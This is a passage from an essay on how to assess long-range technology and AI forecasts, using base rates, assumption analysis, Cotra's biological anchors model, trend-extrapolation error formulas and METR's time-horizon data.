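Everyone's scores got worse over longer periods, but so did the baseline's, because more countries change in 25 years than in five. Comparing the two is therefore more informative. The nuclear specialists' score was about a third of the baseline's at ten years and half of it at 25. For borders, the forecasters' scores were about two-thirds of the baseline's at five and ten years, and about seven-eighths at 25. These fractions are rough because the published scores are rounded, which also makes the five-year nuclear comparison useless.

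In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) measured discrimination separately, as the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, this probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for the nuclear specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the others. For borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

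They think the difference lies in how regular the causes are. A country needs certain technical means and political motives to build a nuclear weapon, and specialists know what these are. Borders change for many local reasons, so knowing about Quebec does little to help someone forecast changes in Eritrea. If the same is true of technology, a long horizon should reduce accuracy less when a technology requires a few well-understood steps than when nobody knows the steps.

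The result is fragile, however, because only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers during the period. The specialists had also given Iran, on average, a 52% chance of becoming one within 25 years, so one more event could have changed the scores noticeably. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and acknowledge that this meant "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The study shows that forecasts can retain some skill over 25 years, but it doesn't show that this is typical.

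It also weakens a popular claim that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. Tetlock's earlier research is often cited for this, but it found only a modest decline in accuracy over time horizons. According to figures that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, took from that research, experts' forecasts explained roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and 13% at longer horizons, mostly three to five years.

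### The sceptical reading

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had kept the data needed to check them. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and few had much reason to try hard, since usually nobody planned to check whether they were right.

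Most studies also lack a convincing baseline. Fye and colleagues concluded that long-range forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of a random guess convincing. Guessing a date at random requires choosing a range of possible dates, and a narrow range around the right answer makes the guesses more accurate.

To get better evidence, Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study from Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. The plan was to grade at least 400 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and Mullins registered the method in advance. Muehlhauser helped choose the sources, looking for serious authors who had put substantial effort into their forecasts. Even so, he advises against drawing major conclusions from the 2018 report.

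Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which skewed the study's accuracy results. A 1975 forecast of which antennas would make up the deep-space communication stations in 1985 was correct, but the study recorded a 13-year error because the same antennas were already in place in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the rate had reached 55% in 1985. The method also favored many forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Such forecasts have no date of first occurrence, and Mullins's method gave many of them a timing error of zero.

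Graders can also be too lenient. The futurist who writes the blog Andy Hinesight found that he and his colleagues had been right about 67% of the time, and was sobered when he reread Albright's results. The two sets of results cover different forecasts, so they don't prove that he was lenient. But a forecaster who grades his own predictions knows what he meant, and hindsight can make a vague prediction seem to describe whatever happened. Dan Luu graded several professional futurists much more harshly. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3% and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score.

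The choice of forecasters matters as much as the grading. People remember old forecasts because they were strikingly right or wrong, so remembered forecasts are poor evidence about the rest. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought about technologies somewhat like advanced AI and were not famous merely for having been right. He concluded that their track record seems fine. This sample is better than a list of famous hits, but it includes only three authors, whose predictions were not independent of one another.

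### Famous failures

The same problem affects anecdotes about experts who were badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), both use two such stories to warn against confident claims that a technology is far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and in 1903 the two of them flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility, which he put at about 10%, and three years later he produced one.

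In *Failures in technology forecasting? A reply to Ord and Yudkowsky* (2020), Michael Aird questions whether the cases were clear failures and whether they were typical. He has a good case on both points. Fermi had given the chain reaction a 10% chance, so its success does not prove him wrong. Wright's remark came after a discouraging season of glider trials and may not have been his considered view. The cases may also be atypical because people rarely retell the story of an inventor who correctly said that a technology was fifty years away.

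The anecdotes show that a technology can arrive soon after someone close to the work has dismissed it. They don't show how often this happens, so an assessor can't get a starting estimate from them. Lists of successful predictions have the same weakness, and Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting, on either side, consist of such lists.

### Two reference classes for one forecast

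Even with good studies, an assessor must decide which past forecasts the new one resembles. In an invented example, a panel of engineers forecasts in October 2026 that driverless lorries will begin carrying paying freight every day in ten countries in 2036. The assessor wants to know how likely this is by the end of that year.

She might choose other forecasts with horizons of up to ten years, about 38% of which succeeded in Fye and colleagues' study. But 38% is the share of events that happened close to the named year, and she needs the share that happened by the end of it. Errors ran early about as often as late, so she can divide the other 62% equally. That gives a 31% chance that the lorries arrive before the window of 2033 to 2039 and a 31% chance that they arrive after it or never. If she also counts half of the window, the probability by the end of 2036 is

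0.31 + 0.38/2 = 0.50

or 50%. If errors are symmetric, the answer is 50% whatever the success rate. A lower rate means that the date is likely to be further out, but in either direction. If she thinks that one in ten such events never happens, and that errors are symmetric for the rest, the estimate falls to 45%.

She might instead choose forecasts from the same field. Self-driving is largely a problem of sensing and computing, so she could use Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication. About 80% of those came true by the predicted date, so her starting estimate would be 80%.

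Both choices are defensible. The first reference class has the right horizon but mixes every field, while the second has a suitable field but a horizon of 33 years. The second may also be very small, because Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields, or about eleven per field if they were equal in size. Nine successes out of eleven are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 50% to nearly 100%. A critic could also classify lorries under transport and start with an estimated success rate below 50%.

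Raising a starting estimate from 50% to 80% takes much more evidence than most later checks provide. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so choosing the second class has the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. A check with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise 50% only to 60%, and 80% to 86%. It would take between three and four independent checks of that strength to get from 50% to 80%.

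The assessor should therefore keep both estimates. She needs to choose between them only if a haulage company would invest differently at 50% than at 80%. In that case, she should look for evidence about which class fits better, such as whether the sensors and software have been getting steadily better and cheaper, as computers had by 1967. If she has to give a single figure before she finds any, the average, 65%, is reasonable, provided she also reports both estimates.

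## Listing the assumptions and finding the ones that matter

A base rate comes from other forecasts. To judge whether a new forecast deserves more or less trust than those did, the assessor has to examine its argument. She lists the premises that lead to the conclusion, including any that the argument needs but the forecaster left out. She then ranks them by how doubtful each one is and how much the conclusion would change if it were false, and looks for evidence on the top few.

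An assumption belongs at the top of the list only if it is doubtful and the forecast depends heavily on it. Every forecast of AI in 2050, for example, assumes that no large asteroid will hit the Earth first. A strike would ruin the forecast, but it is so unlikely that the assessor can ignore it. She can also ignore a doubtful assumption if the forecast would be much the same without it.

Missing premises are the hardest to find, because the forecaster may never have thought about them. Armstrong and colleagues reconstructed several for the Dartmouth proposal of 1955. The Dartmouth researchers were used to getting useful results from simple models of complicated problems, and they seem to have assumed that the same approach would work for language and abstract thought. They also seem to have assumed that tasks people find easy would be easy for computers, since computers could already do calculations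 that took people great skill. Finally, anyone who expected AI from machines like the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time with only 73,728 bits of memory, was assuming that most of the processing in a human brain is wasted.

The assumption about easy tasks belonged at the top of the list because much of the plan depended on it and philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. Nobody in 1955 could have shown that the assumption was false, but an assessor could have noticed how little evidence supported it and lowered her confidence in the plan.

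Armstrong and colleagues allow an assessor to supply assumptions that the forecaster never consciously made, because the aim is to find out what people really disagree about. The assessor should label these assumptions as her own, as she should with an extracted prediction.

### Core assumptions and assumption drag

The political scientist William Ascher gave the classic argument for examining assumptions before methods. In *Forecasting* (1978), he compared past forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with what had happened. He concluded that accuracy depended mainly on the core assumptions, those that would materially change the forecast if they were different, and much less on the choice of method. A method works out what follows from the assumptions, so even a sophisticated one cannot correct a forecast that starts from the wrong ones.

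In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. His hardware forecast was nearly right, but he had also assumed that human-level AI would follow once computers were as powerful as a brain, and it didn't. By 1999 he had moved his date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

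Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for the habit of relying on core assumptions that evidence has shown to be outdated. For example, American population forecasters kept assuming low birth rates after the post-war baby boom had begun. This mistake is easy to make because a few years of new data may be only noise, and a forecaster who borrows an assumption from another field may not hear that specialists there have dropped it.

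An assessor can check for outdated assumptions by noting the date of the evidence behind each core assumption and looking for anything newer. Some assumptions about AI go out of date within months. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland relied heavily on the growth of AI time horizons, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026 they cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Their forecasts for AI that can automate coding moved about a year and a half earlier, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Lifland also gave weight to how well coding agents worked in practice. Anyone still quoting the pair's January dates in May was relying on a growth rate that the two forecasters had abandoned.

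### Effort and new ideas

The assumption that hard work will be enough deserves a separate check in any technology forecast. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", progress that people can confidently expect from work and money, from "insight", progress that needs an unexpected idea. Most projects need some of both.

Progress is fairly predictable when it comes from steady work by many people, but much harder to predict when it depends on insight. Moore's law has held for decades because the work of many engineers averages out to a steady rate. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century, and nobody could work out when they will succeed by counting them or adding up their budgets. If building AGI is more like proving the Riemann hypothesis than like improving a chip, its date is far more uncertain than it would appear from a graph of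 computing power.

A forecaster who predicts that continued effort will produce a technology has to show that no new idea is needed. Armstrong and colleagues think that few AI forecasts do this convincingly, but they make an exception for forecasts of whole brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned brain. An assessor can ask what work remains, whether anyone has done it on a smaller scale, and whether more effort is still producing better results.

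If the evidence is mixed, she can weight the two cases as she would for a conditional forecast. In an invented example, a technology has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 if effort is enough and a 10% chance if it needs a new idea. If she is 60% confident that effort is enough, the overall probability is 46%.

This assumption can change a forecast greatly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed one model that treats progress as a series of insights. The model extrapolates from the number of major discoveries since 1945, assuming a steady rate, and relies on a guess about what fraction of the discoveries needed for AI people had already made. It gave an 8% chance of AI by 2050 and a median date after the year 3000. The biological anchors forecast described below, which is based on growing computing power, gave 47% by 2050. But the insight model is no more secure, because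 its answer depends on how many insights remain, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's staff gave it 3% of their weight across five models, against 50% for biological anchors.

### Multiplying the steps

Many arguments work only if every step holds. If an argument has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. Each step looks safe, yet the conclusion is more likely to fail than to hold.

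The steps in a real argument are rarely independent. The probability for each step should assume that the earlier ones have held, and this often makes it higher. If the first of five steps has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all five hold is about 65%. If the assessor knows only that each step has an 80% chance on its own, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps either all hold or all fail, and 0% if exactly one step fails every time, with each step equally likely to be the one that fails.

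The whole brain emulation model in Epoch AI's review estimates separately when there will be enough computing power, enough funding, good enough brain scans and enough understanding of neuroscience, then takes the latest of the four dates. It treats the dates as independent, although better scans would probably help neuroscientists too. The model gives a 25% chance of emulation by 2050. Four independent requirements, each with a 70% chance of being met by then, would give about the same figure (24%), but if all four were always met at the same time, the chance would be 70%.

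There may also be other ways to reach the outcome. Return to the five-step argument with a 33% chance, and suppose that the technology has a 30% chance of arriving by some other route if the argument fails. The total is then

0.33 + 0.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.53

or 53%. An assessor who reports 33% as the probability of the technology has assumed, without saying so, that nobody will find another way.

The choice of how many steps to count is the most easily abused part of the method. If a critic splits each of the five steps into three and gives each part a seemingly generous 90% chance, the total falls from 33% to 21%, although nobody has learned anything new. Each part would need a probability of about 93% to leave the original estimate unchanged. People find it hard to judge such small differences, so a fine enough division can make almost any claim look unlikely. Listing many alternative routes to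 a technology can likewise make it look likely. If five independent routes each have a modest 20% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 67%.

After splitting a step into parts, the assessor can multiply her estimates for the parts and ask whether she would have given the same figure for the whole step. If not, she should work out which figure she believes before using either. She should split a step only when the parts need different evidence.

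### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) is a useful case because she stated most of her assumptions, and later evidence bears on several of them. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She warned that the report might contain errors and did not yet reflect the organisation's official view. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument has four main premises:

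1. A large enough neural network, trained with enough computation by methods like those of 2020, would be transformative.
2. Biology gives a rough guide to how much computation is enough.
3. Developers will be able to afford more computation over time, because it will get cheaper and they will spend more on it.
4. Better algorithms will keep reducing the computation needed for a given result, so that each unit of computation achieves about 30% more every year.

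The biological "anchors" in the second premise are several estimates of computation. One is the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another is all the computation animals' nervous systems performed while humans evolved. Others start from the size of the brain and depend on whether the AI must learn to plan over seconds or over much longer periods. The estimates run from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers use to measure computation. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had used about 10²³.

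According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra weighted these estimates by how plausible she found them and reserved a 10% probability that they were all too low. She then calculated when developers could afford the computation. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra herself put the median at roughly 2050.

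### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky disputed the first two premises. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can graph the first but knows almost nothing about the other two. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thought they used computation just as differently, so the brain's computation was no better a guide to when AGI would arrive.

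He also thought that researchers would find a cheaper approach before they could afford Cotra's, which would make her date too late. He admits that this is in tension with his other complaint, because if her approach might not work at all, her date could just as well be too early. He concluded that we can learn very little from her method, and he expected AGI sooner for other reasons.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the forecast doesn't depend on anyone taking the approach Cotra described. She had estimated when a brute-force approach would become affordable, and by then somebody might well have used it or found a cheaper one. Her estimate is therefore a soft upper bound on the date, and a new approach to AI would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with energy, because AI systems had been improving as developers used more computation, and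 he saw no similar reason to use power consumption as a guide.

Karnofsky's reply is persuasive only if the brute-force approach would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and guessed that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar approach probably would work, given enough computation and decades of further research. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the first premise, which no estimate of the brain's computation can settle.

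People can accept Cotra's later premises and still reject her conclusion. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports how superforecasters in a tournament on existential risk estimated some of the same inputs, including the price of computation and spending on it. With their figures, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters' own median was 3.75%. If they thought AI could arrive only in the way the model describes, the two figures would imply that they gave the rest of the model about an 11% chance of being right. An assessor who checked only the inputs they had estimated would have missed most of the disagreement.

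### How the assumptions turned out

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Epoch AI explains that she had lowered her standard for what counts as transformative and become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough. She was still using the same model, so the shift came from changes to its assumptions.

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a 2025 review by John Crox that drew on Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation. She had left out the growing length of training runs, but this mattered less than her underestimate of algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI put at about 200%. With Epoch AI's figure, effective compute, which combines algorithmic progress with growth in computation, grew about 10.7-fold a year.

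A simplified version of the model shows how much each assumption matters. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations, which is 12 factors of ten more than GPT-3 used. If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the wait from 2020 is

12 / log₁₀ *g* years

With *g* = 2.5, the wait is 30 years, which matches Cotra's median of about 2050. The table changes one value at a time. The starting values are illustrative, since Cotra's own model used a range of requirements and varying growth rates.

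| Change to the simplified model | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| AI needs 100 times as much computation | 2055 |
| AI needs a hundredth of the computation | 2045 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 2036 |
| All effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year | 2032 |

A hundredfold error about the brain moves the forecast date by only five years, while the error about algorithms moves it by 14. The choice of anchor still matters because the estimates span 28 orders of magnitude, and going from the lowest to the highest would add about 70 years. Most critics reasonably concentrated on the anchors, but algorithmic progress also belonged near the top of the list of assumptions. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

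Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model called AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, which is the 1.7-fold improvement in the table. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, but nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI that way. One argument for assuming faster progress was that researchers had already found many of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, but not for the hardest tasks. Later research supported this argument, according to Alexander. Using the study's rate unchanged would have corrected only about half of Cotra's 14-year error.

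Two critics came close to finding the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model's complexity hid its dependence on a few rough guesses. He mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly and thought Moore's law mattered more. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher writing about two years after the report, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also complained that Cotra had used single values for such uncertain inputs, which made the forecast overconfident. Giving each input a range would have helped more than a better single guess, and a computer can vary all the inputs at once.

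Alexander reports that Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model originally gave 2043 and gives 2030 with Epoch AI's figures. The date moved partly because of the new growth rates and partly because Crox cut the estimate of the computation needed for AGI about ten-thousandfold, on the grounds that AI systems could already automate a small share of AI research. That estimate is a judgement, and it is much harder to check than a growth rate.

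The first premise has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. AI systems kept improving with more computation well beyond the level of GPT-3, and Alexander sees no change of approach large enough to invalidate the model. The main candidate for such a change is the move in 2024 to systems that use much more computation while answering a question. That move added to the existing approach rather than replacing it, though Yudkowsky's defenders could fairly count it as the kind of change he had in mind.

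Alexander's conclusion that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible is too strong. In spring 2026, FRI's experts still gave 2050 as their median for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. The evidence does show that one of Cotra's core assumptions was badly wrong, and that correcting it makes the forecast earlier. A reader in 2020 who noticed how little support that assumption had, and decided that AI must be further away, would have adjusted the forecast in the wrong direction.

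## Testing a forecast that extends a trend

Cotra's largest error was in a growth rate, and many technology forecasts are little more than an estimated growth rate. The forecaster fits a line to past performance, usually on a logarithmic scale so that steady percentage growth looks straight, and extends it to the performance level of interest. An assessor can test such a forecast in four ways. She can make the same forecast from an earlier date and compare it with what happened, which is called a hindcast. She can fit the line to a different past period, or work out how fast the error should grow as the forecast extends further into the future. She can also ask whether the trend would still have held if events had gone slightly differently.

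### Hindcasts

A hindcast tests a model by fitting it only to data up to some past date and comparing its predictions with what followed. A line that fits the whole record well has not passed this test, because it was drawn using the data it would have had to predict.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to acrylic fibre and Japanese beer. From each year with at least five earlier cost changes on record for a technology, they averaged the latest five and projected that average forward to each later year in the data. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, but the forecasts overlap so much that they amount to far fewer independent tests.

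Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop, so the method may look better in these hindcasts than it would have in use. Farmer and Lafond say their basic results do not depend on which data they include.

An assessor who runs her own hindcast should also check whether anyone has revised the old data since. If so, she should use the figures a forecaster would have had at the time.

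### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond also derived how large the errors should be. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's performance as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of *K*. Forecasters do not know the true drift, so they estimate it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. They then add this estimate to the latest value once for each of the *τ* years ahead.

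Part of the error comes from shocks that have not happened yet. There will be *τ* of them, each with variance *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute

*τK*²

The rest comes from the estimate of the drift. It is an average of *m* changes, each with variance *K*², so its own variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats this error every year, which multiplies it by *τ* and its variance by *τ*²:

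*τ*²*K*²/*m*

Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the expected squared error is the sum:

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With ten past changes, the expected squared error is 7.5*K*² five years ahead and 20*K*² ten years ahead, so the typical error (the square root) is about 2.7*K* and 4.5*K*. The two parts of the squared error are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Further ahead, most of the error comes from the drift, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the distance.

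For the cost of transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 a year in natural logarithms (a fall of about 39%) and a *K* of 0.24. A ten-year forecast based on ten past changes would be a 148-fold fall in cost. The typical error is 4.5 × 0.24, or about 1.07, which is a factor of 2.9, so the actual fall might easily be 50-fold or 430-fold. At this rate of progress, that error means reaching a given cost only about two years early or late. Aluminium has a drift of −0.02 and a *K* of 0.08. Its typical ten-year error is larger than the whole forecast improvement, so the trend is almost useless for predicting when a given cost will be reached.

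Technologies that improved faster generally also had larger shocks. Given the relationship Farmer and Lafond found between the speed of improvement and the size of the shocks, a ten-year forecast based on ten past changes is typically off by about four years' worth of progress.

These figures are low for two reasons. First, forecasters have to estimate *K* as well as the drift, which multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). With ten past changes, this raises the typical ten-year error from 4.5 to 5.1 times the estimated *K*. With only five, the expected squared error doubles. Second, shocks tend to persist, so one good year often follows another. If the correlation between one year's change and the next is 0.4 (an invented figure), the typical ten-year error rises from 4.5*K* to 5.8*K*, even when *K* is known. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for such correlation, the formula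 matched their hindcast errors well. Those errors reflect several sudden breaks in trend, which were not common or large enough to make the forecasts worthless.

An ordinary fitted line treats each departure from the trend as temporary. In a random walk, a shock permanently changes the level from which later progress starts, so the two models give different estimates of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

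Forecasters can also extrapolate from production rather than time. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total amount of it ever produced. Nagy and colleagues (2013), quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. However, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them should therefore add little to an assessor's confidence.

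Both laws seem to forecast costs better than experts do. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts based on the laws with expert forecasts for six energy technologies, checking both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges, though both sets of forecasts mostly underestimated progress. Experts can also overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

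### Would the trend have survived a different history?

A hindcast needs a record with many data points, but some famous trends have only four or five. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, treats human history as a series of jumps to faster growth, including the arrival of hunting, farming and industry. He uses their timing to estimate when the next jump will come and how fast the economy will grow after it. He expects the jump to come from AI, in particular from emulations of human brains. Holding back half of such a short series would leave too few points to establish a trend.

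Armstrong and Sotala proposed the counterfactual resiliency check for cases like this. The assessor imagines a different history, in which she may change anything the model leaves out. If the model doesn't include geography, for instance, she may imagine that coal deposits were in different places.

Hanson's series does badly on this check. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a different climate could have confined early humans to certain regions and changed the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution, or Europe might have started one later without large coal reserves. Any of these changes would have produced a different series and a different forecast for AI. Moore's law does much better. It is hard to think of a small change to history that would have stopped engineers from improving chips, as long as there was still a market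 economy and no great catastrophe. Moore's law therefore rests on those two assumptions, and an assessor can ask whether each will continue to hold.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns falls between the two. It combines biological evolution, human technology and computing into one accelerating trend that leads to a "singularity". The computing part relies on Moore's law and shares its resilience. The evolutionary part looks much weaker. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had missed, intelligent animals might have appeared many millions of years later or not at all, and the dates on Kurzweil's curve would have been different. His forecast is safer if it depends only on the computing part, but then the billions of years of evolution don't support it.

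The check depends heavily on what the assessor believes about history. An assessor who thinks that the industrial revolution needed Protestantism, and that Protestantism was a fluke of Martin Luther's life, will conclude that Hanson's dates were an accident. Someone who thinks that industry was bound to appear at about that time will conclude the opposite. Armstrong and Sotala accept this, and say that the purpose is to find out where people disagree rather than to refute the model. In this example, anyone who uses Hanson's series has to claim either that Protestantism was inevitable or that industry did not need it. Historians can usefully debate that claim, unlike the question of whether a curve looks convincing.

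Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, because a trend that would have held under many different histories can still reach a physical limit.

### METR's time horizons

Many AI forecasts now depend on a trend published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to each model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long a task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

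METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months since 2019. A simple hindcast can test that trend against later results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so the forecast for February 2026 would have been about three hours. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, about two doublings above the forecast. METR's estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), but even the bottom of that range is above three hours.

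Cotra made a similar forecast in advance, which she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She estimated the longest horizon that any model would have by the end of 2026. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She allowed for a possible recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. By May, METR was reporting at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already above her 20th percentile with more than half the year left.

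### Changing the fitting window

The long-run trend failed because growth had sped up, so the forecast depends on how far back the fit goes. METR (2026) published doubling times fitted over three periods when it revised its tasks in January. The table uses each doubling time to forecast when a model will have a horizon of 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The forecasts start from 12 hours at the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, so reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings.

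| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are 13 months apart, although all three fits use METR's data. A confidence interval from one fit doesn't show this spread. METR's 95% interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives dates from March to October 2027, which exclude the dates from the other two fits. The interval reflects how the result might change with a new set of tasks, but not with a new window.

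A short window is better if the growth rate has changed, but it leaves fewer data points. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, halving *m* doubles the part of the squared error that comes from estimating the drift. As an invented example, suppose the horizon changes in half-yearly steps with a *K* of half a doubling. A forecast 18 months ahead from one three-year window would then have a typical error of about one doubling, or four and a half months at the 131-day rate. That error is much smaller than the difference between the windows' forecasts.

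The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, removing some flawed ones and adding new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89, partly because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A hindcast from 2023 that used the new GPT-4 estimate would rely on information that wasn't available in 2023.

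Some of the growth since 2023 may also have been easier to achieve than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose almost steadily elsewhere. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40.

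This could have made growth in the recent windows look misleadingly fast, but growth stayed fast after o1. An increase from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months is a doubling about every 100 days. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the doubling time was about 150 days. The 196.5-day rate therefore looks too slow for a forecast made in 2026, which leaves a choice between the two shorter windows.

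Evidence from inside Anthropic also favours recent data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on the company's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought the use of AI in research caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this figure. It also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

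Outsiders cannot examine most of this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, progress may slow when spending growth slows. If AI is speeding up its own development, the growth rate may keep rising, and a straight line would not fit the trend.

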